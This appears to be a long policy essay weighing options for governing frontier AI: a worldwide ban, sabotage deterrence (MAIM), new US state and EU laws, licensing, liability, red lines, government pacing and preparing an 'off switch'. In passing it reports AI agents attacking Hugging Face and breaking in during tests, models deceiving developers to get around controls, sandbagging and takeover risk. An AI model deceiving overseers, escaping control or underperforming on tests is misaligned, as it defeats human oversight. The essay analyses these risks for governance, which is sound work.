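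Attackers would also need to be sure of their target. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 200 suspicious buildings, two of which hide illegal training runs. If the agencies flag 90 per cent of the illegal sites but also 5 per cent of the others, they will flag about twelve buildings, ten of them wrongly. Inspectors could rule out most of these errors by visiting, but a country outside the treaty would probably not let them in.

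The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of scholars who study internet policy, argues that nobody could enforce a pause on an unwilling government "of sufficient size and power". This is right about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Force might stop a small country that broke a ban, but the ban would still need both of them to agree to it.

### Deterrence without a treaty

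In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threats of sabotage instead of a ban. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that countries will break treaties that have no verification or threat of force behind them. In their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power warns the others that it will sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country lasting dominance or to escape control. They believe this situation already exists, whether or not governments recognize it.

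The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Agents might then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that failed, a government could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by building underground, which might take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

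MAIM resembles a verified ban more than a voluntary moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation steps to one another, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. The main difference is that a ban sets a rule in advance, while under MAIM each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. This saves years of negotiation, but developers can't be sure where the limits are. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that countries' red lines on AI are unclear, and that a lead of a few months might provoke a strike.

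Secret sabotage adds to the uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a threat deters only if the target knows that someone is carrying it out. A government that can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault might carry on after a real attack or retaliate for one that never happened.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide to an AI race. Suppose a first strike uses resources worth I, succeeds with probability π, and brings retaliation that does damage D if it fails. The strike is worth trying only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 910 when the chance is one in ten. A country that can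 reliably retaliate therefore makes an attack pointless, and both sides can safely wait. In an AI race, waiting would not be safe, because the loser might be unable to retaliate once the winner dominated every field, and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI.

MAIM's supporters could reply that states would act before the race ended, while both sides still had their missiles. That requires sabotage to keep working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Carlsmith also thinks the arrangement looks unstable, though he thinks one advantage is that it could emerge without a treaty.

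Governments may be less willing to attack than either plan assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that countries have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but says they probably would not do so over AI for now. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it.

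MIRI presents its agreement as a way to avoid such attacks, since governments that feared superintelligence might otherwise act alone. Inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would give them something else to try first. This argument is persuasive if governments are already close to using force, but otherwise a treaty that authorises attacks could create a new risk of war.

### Would a ban need a surveillance state?

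The Internet Governance Project says an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide." It also warns against treating AI as a weapon, because national security claims tend to override individual rights. The American government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to deny civilians strong encryption so that it could keep spying.

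*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the book's website, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies without becoming totalitarian. A frontier model needs so many specialised chips that inspectors could leave ordinary people alone. The page accepts that in perhaps ten years someone could do meaningful AI development on a laptop, but only if companies keep improving chips and algorithms.

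This is a good reply for the early years of a ban, but it gets weaker as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Carlsmith finds chip monitoring somewhat frightening, and thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was doing secret research would be far more frightening.

Scher and colleagues would enforce a ban through existing national agencies and laws, so it would not necessarily need a world government. The harder problem is deciding when development may resume. An American aviation regulator can approve an aircraft without building any itself, and manufacturers trust it with their designs. Carlsmith points out that no international body has that trust. The United States and China would each expect the other's inspectors to pass on its secrets. Governments might respond by merging all development into one project or letting the strongest country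 enforce the rules, and either would concentrate a great deal of power. Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight between independent bodies whose powers expire after a set time, although countries could restart the race when those powers lapse.

### Would the least scrupulous developers win?

If careful developers stop, careless ones may continue in secret or in countries that have not joined the ban. A ban that exempted national security would move the work into military laboratories, where the public would know even less about it. Carlsmith adds that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries, and complains that people worried about AI safety are often unwilling to admit this risk.

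This objection applies less to a worldwide ban than to a national one, because a worldwide ban would also bind China and cut off chips to countries that don't join. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to bind governments as well as companies, which would remove the military exemption. Secret projects could continue, but they would have far fewer chips and staff than today's leading companies, so a ban would at least slow them down. Even a slow project could still win, though, because the ban would have stopped its competitors.

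### Would progress jump when the ban ended?

A ban that stopped only training would let chips and better algorithms accumulate. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers would end a three-year halt with about 420 times as much effective computing power as before. They might then make several years of progress in months, with no time to learn from the models in between.

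The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research and allows limits on chip production, which answers much of this objection. Governments could also end the ban gradually. Carlsmith wants restrictions to continue at each new level of capability, so that developers show one step is safe before taking the next. The objection is therefore much stronger against a simple pause in training than against a broader ban, although a broader ban needs more monitoring.

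### What delay would cost people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure many of the diseases that kill them. A ban could exempt narrower medical AI, as the draft agreement would, but nobody knows how much of the benefit that would preserve. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

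Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, starts with these assumptions:

- Only the interests of people alive today count.
- Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it they have about 1,400, because everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old.
- If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately.

If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. Here x is the risk of disaster, 1,400 is the number of years people could expect to live after a successful launch, and 40 is the number they could expect without one. That holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

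Waiting is a third option, since research may make a later launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m₁ the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400), and k the rate at which research reduces the risk of disaster. On these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile while the risk of disaster exceeds (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀). If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent. The table gives Bostrom's results for several starting risks.

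| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

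A higher starting risk generally justifies a longer delay, but only if research is making progress. If progress is very fast, the best delay is shorter because the work is soon done. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. The old and the ill should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who are more likely to survive a delay.

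The model probably overestimates the harm of a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Carlsmith uses 0.75 per cent, which is close to the actual rate. That figure is too low for a long delay, because the people now alive will get older, so the best answer for them lies between the answers those two rates give.

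The larger disagreement is over whether to count future generations. Carlsmith calls ignoring them a glaring moral omission. For them, the main danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this background risk at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. The next table applies the same rule to all three figures, with research cutting the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year. For Carlsmith's two figures, it also assumes that a successful launch would remove the background risk.

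| Cost of waiting | 1% risk at start | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year (Bostrom) | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years |
| 0.75% of people die each year (Carlsmith) | Launch now | 10 years | 19 years |
| 0.1% yearly risk of another catastrophe (Carlsmith) | 7 months | 29 years | 38 years |

At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay grows from months to decades as more weight is given to future generations relative to people now alive. The case for the longest delays is doubtful, because safety research would have to keep reducing the risk at the same rate for a generation, and a strict ban might slow that research too.

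Bostrom thinks progress would be fastest once researchers had the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly towards advanced AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Supporters of a ban would answer that a system able to escape control might do so before anyone deployed it, and that a finished model is much harder to police than a training run. Bostrom also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

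Carlsmith thinks a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and that this would be easy for at least a few years. He therefore wants governments to build the means to stop AI development and to use them if necessary. But he disagrees with campaigners who would put all their effort into a ban and give up on making AI safe. He also rejects very high standards for ending a ban, such as a formal proof of safety, because each extra year has downsides. By that reasoning, the Future of Life Institute's demand for broad scientific consensus could keep a ban going after it had started to do more harm than good.

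### What if the danger is not real?

The Internet Governance Project thinks the whole argument rests on a mistake, and has published research disputing that self-improving AI would become all-powerful and autonomous. It also points out that three years after the 2023 open letter, humans had not gone extinct and American unemployment was only 4.3 per cent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, is probably the best-known sceptic. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence just by getting larger, and that engineers can design later systems to stay within limits that people set.

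If the sceptics are right, a ban is a mistake even if future generations are counted. In the table above, a starting risk of 1 per cent justifies a delay of at most seven months. But three years without a disaster are weak evidence for their view, because the warnings mainly concern systems more capable than any that existed in those years. The unemployment figure has even less to do with whether anyone could control such systems.

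Carlsmith suggests that sceptics ask what would change their minds, and what they would then want governments to be able to do. Chip registers and tested inspection methods take years to prepare but cost much less than a ban. A sceptic could support them as insurance without agreeing to stop anything now, provided governments did not use them for other purposes.

### How long could a ban last?

Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades, and their proposed agreement has no end date. Yudkowsky and Soares think eighty years might be enough. They would use the time to make some people intelligent enough to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the method and the enhanced people would have to grow up before they could start work.

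Better algorithms might end the ban sooner. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10 per cent of the paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 per cent in about four and a half. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that the computing power needed falls tenfold each year, which would shorten those times to one year and two years. These figures assume the ban would not slow research. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining the ban for a few years, and possibly much longer, but doubts it could for decades.

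A member might also leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a notice period of four months. That is fairly short, since about 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer ones. Yet a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a large frontier training run in about five weeks, so a notice period would protect the other members only if inspectors kept the chips switched off until it ended. If the ban had a fixed end date, developers who expected governments not to renew it would spend its last months preparing to race.

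The ban could also last too long. Bostrom worries that a temporary halt might become permanent because officials keep extending it, or because the public comes to see the technology as unthinkable. The risk would be greater with a worldwide ban than a national one, since no country could show the others the benefits of developing AI.

How much a short ban would achieve depends on how much progress researchers make during it. If the risk of disaster started at 50 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, it would still be about 30 per cent after five years. If it halved every year, it would be below 2 per cent. Carlsmith would therefore let researchers keep studying AI systems, and use AI to help them, while development was restricted. Yudkowsky and Soares have less faith in that research, so they need a much longer ban, which would be much harder to maintain.

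## What lies between company promises and a ban?

Three American states and the European Union have already made some of AI companies' promises compulsory. Stronger proposals would let an agency block dangerous models, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or let governments control how fast AI advances.

### What the new laws require

The three state laws are close copies of one another. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU law applies more broadly.

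| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Most general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties from 10²⁵ |
| What developers publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of the training data |
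| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but the European Commission can test models itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

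All three states also require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will operate in those states anyway.

Two of the three laws, New York's and Illinois's, have yet to take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney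 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Which promises are now binding

The most important change is that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires the company to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken the rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking California's law, so long as it published its reasons. None of the three states requires a company to hold back a dangerous model.

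The state laws cover four of the OECD's six steps of due diligence (management, risk assessment, prevention and reporting), but only for catastrophic risks. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Biased lending, fake sexual images and the treatment of data workers fall outside that definition. Companies do not have to consult the people a model might harm, or remedy the harm, unless another law requires it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly gives victims no right to sue.

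The duty to report incidents is also narrow. An incident counts if it causes a catastrophe, if someone dies or is injured after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so only the last criterion could have required the company to report the attack, and its lawyers could have disputed whether the increase in risk was material. Anthropic's four break-ins during testing involved no injury and no attempt at concealment, so they probably would not have counted. The public will learn little from the reports because all three states keep them confidential and plan to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting with California's in January 2027.

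The American fines are too small to matter to the largest companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The European fine of three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion at that rate, which is large enough to be a deterrent. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which no state office can do under these three laws.

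Illinois has the strictest checks in America. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, but need not judge whether the framework is any good. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026).

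### An agency that can say no

In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers each published a plan for outside testing before release, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block models from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under government oversight, like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an American-led international forum, modelled on the IAEA, that would certify countries as well as companies and deny frontier models to those that failed.

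Amodei's agency is the only one of the three that could stop a release immediately, but it would still need a standard for approving models. Aviation inspectors have learned from decades of crashes how strong a wing must be, but nobody knows what test result shows that a model will stay under control. The agency could at least require evidence and refuse a model when the evidence was poor.

A review before release also comes too late for harm that happens inside the company, such as the break-ins of 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests adding approval before training, and reports from data centres on how customers use them. Before training, an agency could judge the developer's security and plans for stopping the training run, though it could not yet test the model. The data centre reports would help the agency notice a company training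 without permission.

The Trump administration has publicly resisted an agency of this kind, but according to Axios, the administration restricted or delayed frontier models twice that summer. One case involved Anthropic and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government is already holding back models without published standards for what a developer has to prove. That is a better argument for a licensing law than the chief executives' endorsements, since their companies would help shape the standards.

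### Liability and insurance

A legislature could instead leave release decisions to companies and make them liable for the damage their models cause. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a $20 billion attack on a power grid. A liable developer would face an expected cost of $20 million a year. It would therefore spend $5 million to halve the chance, which it would not do if it didn't have to pay for the damage.

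Liability works only while the company can pay for the damage. If a disaster cost $20 trillion, even a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, could pay less than a tenth of it. The company would leave the rest of the harm out of its calculations. Compulsory insurance helps a little, because an insurer would want to inspect the company's precautions before setting a price. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and all of them must contribute to a common fund if any one has a serious accident. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices, and would probably cap their coverage. Courts could also award extra damages for a small accident that might easily have been a huge one, which would make companies pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe happened.

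The EU is moving in this direction for ordinary harms. From 9 December 2026, member countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. An injured person won't need to prove that the maker was negligent, but will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury.

### Red lines

A red line forbids one capability or kind of behaviour without restricting the rest of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at three frontier developers, asked governments to have enforceable red lines in operation by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that they did not specify what the lines should be. A 2024 statement, also signed by senior Chinese scientists, had named several: AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, launches cyberattacks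 on its own, or deliberately does badly in tests. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not agreed on enforceable red lines.

These red lines are hard to define. A rule against autonomous cyberattacks could forbid carrying one out, which is already a crime for the people responsible. Or it could forbid building a model that can carry one out, which would cover Anthropic's Mythos and probably its successors. Testing for deliberate underperformance is also difficult, because the models that most need to be caught are the ones trying to pass the test. Red lines are most promising where almost every government already agrees about the harm, as with biological weapons.

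### Pacing by government order

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has worked out how the US government could slow its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared a week after the July letter in which AI employees asked for such tools. It offers four options:

| Option | What the government limits | Main difficulty |
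|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies may use their chips only to serve customers | Companies can store up data and ideas for later |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is least useful |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide which work counts as AI research |
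| Risk limit | No company may exceed a set chance of catastrophe each month | Nobody can measure the chance objectively |

Under the second option, a company with a million chips could use at most 50,000 of them to make its models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check this. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety projects, so if it used the safety allowance to improve a product, competitors would get the improvement too. Auditors therefore would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, which is often unclear. The company also could not train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since it might otherwise get customers to do its research.

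The third option slows progress most when progress is fastest. If AI improves gradually, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only slightly. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research on its successor.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit in principle, because it lets a company advance when it can do so safely. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The illustrative limit is 1 per cent a month. Three companies that each ran that risk for 17 months would together have about a 40 per cent chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. The group considers this a large improvement because it assumes that the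 risk at full speed would be 75 per cent. For comparison, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per hour of flight. A supporter of a ban could reasonably object to letting anyone continue at 40 per cent. The group answers that one country cannot get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China.

It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese models are only four to eight months behind, but their developers would have fewer American advances to copy. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. Domestic pacing could therefore gain about a year, though recent estimates that some Chinese models lag by only three months suggest it might be less.

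The trigger for aggressive pacing is "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The team's median forecasts for this ranged from 2027 to 2030 in the summer, then shortened sharply in November. Automated Coder is a poor trigger for a law because it depends on what a company would do in a situation it will never face. The team itself warns that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees it has passed this one. A regulator would do better to use something it could measure, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research.

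### Plan A

AI Futures Project also has a larger, international proposal. *AI 2040 Plan A* describes a future in which American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this path but gives it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

In the scenario, several alarming AI models lead an American president to believe that nobody is in control, and China agrees to a deal partly because it is losing the race. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries declare their computing power and pause training, then resume it with all AI research made public. They move their chips into data centres that each can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train better models up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most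 brilliant humans, lock the models inside guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

Unlike an indefinite ban, Plan A keeps AI development moving. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario and published in Astral Codex Ten, argues that the longer a deal lasts, the likelier it is to collapse or to let a secret project catch up. Plan A projects that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Based on Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips, they would miss about 300,000. If each of those matched an H100 and they all worked together, they could finish a large present-day frontier training run in twelve days. Plan A nevertheless estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on a decisive AI needing far more computing power than today's models, and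 nobody knows whether it would.

Critics have concentrated on the politics. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. The two governments are supposed to raise the ceiling together, but they may disagree about whether a model is safe. Dave Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a president cannot simply order all this, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to approve treaties. Even a sympathetic author who works at METR writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that publishing all research would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets, and expects a more limited system of outside auditors.

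### Building the means to halt first

A more modest idea is to prepare for a halt without starting one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls these preparations an "Off Switch". They consist of the chip records, inspection methods, laws and institutions that governments would need to stop frontier AI on demand. The paper leaves the decision to use the switch until there is political will. A stricter version would name the trigger in advance, for example an AI system that escapes its developer's control and causes deaths, or a measured doubling in the speed of AI research.

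The best argument for preparing early is timing. In the AI Futures Project's example, a year and a half passes between Automated Coder and AI that beats the top experts at nearly everything. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. A government that waited for the trigger before starting work might have its inspectors in place only as that period ended.

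Governments and companies can begin some of this now. They could agree which auditors would enter which company and what the auditors could see, test a rule that reserves 5 to 20 per cent of computing power for published safety research, and fit monitoring equipment in a few data centres. A switch to shut off a single company's models is a much smaller measure, but politicians have started to ask for one. Governor Hochul said in September that New York might need an AI "kill switch" (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*).

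People who want a ban can support the preparations because a ban would require them, and people who oppose one can support them as insurance. Barnett and Scher argue that even someone unworried about losing control of AI might want them to guard against terrorism or a destabilising arms race. The two sides would stop agreeing if the trigger were met and the opponents said the evidence was unclear.

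Some supporters of a ban refuse for that reason. They think AI is already dangerous enough to stop, and that companies would use each year of preparation to make models that are harder to control. A promise to halt under certain conditions also resembles the safety frameworks that companies adopted and later weakened. Some opponents refuse because they expect that governments, once they have a monitoring system, will use it to respond to smaller dangers than the one they named, or to watch citizens and commercial rivals. Both worries are reasonable, and a treaty could partly address them by setting a numerical trigger, giving the decision to a body that no developer controls, and making the inspectors' powers expire unless governments renew them.

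### The options on the five tests

| Option | Can lawmakers define it? | Can anyone verify it? | Would governments agree? | Is enforcement tolerable? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state and EU laws | Yes | Weakly; companies mostly report on themselves | They already have | Yes, but American fines are tiny | Congress could override the states |
| Approval before release | Partly; there is no settled pass mark | Yes, with full access to models | Perhaps within one country | Yes, though useful models arrive later | Only with constant new tests |
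| Liability and insurance | Courts decide each case | Only if victims can trace the harm | Each country can act alone | Yes, but not for the largest disasters | Yes |
| Red lines | Easy to name, hard to test | Partly; models may hide abilities | Likeliest for biological weapons | Yes, if the lines are narrow | Until a model crosses one unnoticed |
| American pacing | Yes for computing shares, no for risk | Yes, with auditors inside companies | Washington opposes it now | Yes, while the lead over China lasts | About a year |
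| Plan A | Partly; nobody settles disputes over the ceiling | Mostly, except for hidden chips | Unlikely | Very expensive | Perhaps a decade or more |
| Conditional halt | Only with a precise trigger | By the same means as a ban | More easily than a ban, until the trigger | Cheap at first, then like a ban | Only if governments maintain an unused system |

The options can be combined. Auditors who become familiar with a developer while checking an Illinois safety framework could later check computing shares, and crossing a red line could trigger a halt.

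### Do strict rules favour the largest companies?

Critics of regulation suspect that the leading developers want rules because only they could comply with them. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 0.015 per cent at Anthropic, based on its recent annual revenue rate.

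Supporters reply that the rules can leave small companies out. The state laws do this with a revenue threshold, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. Anyone who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can also afford to write a safety report. This is a good answer for the present laws, which may even be too lenient, because a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. It would have to report serious incidents, but the state laws' main fines apply only to large developers.

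That answer is less convincing for the stronger proposals. A rule that 70 per cent of computing power must serve customers would favour established companies, because a newcomer without enough customers might have to leave chips idle. A standards body that the industry funds could write tests around its members' own methods. Developers of open-weight models would find approval hardest to get, although there is good reason to be stricter with models that nobody can recall. A government could reduce established companies' advantage by funding the tests through a levy on revenue and keeping developers off the body that sets the pass mark. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office once its law takes effect.
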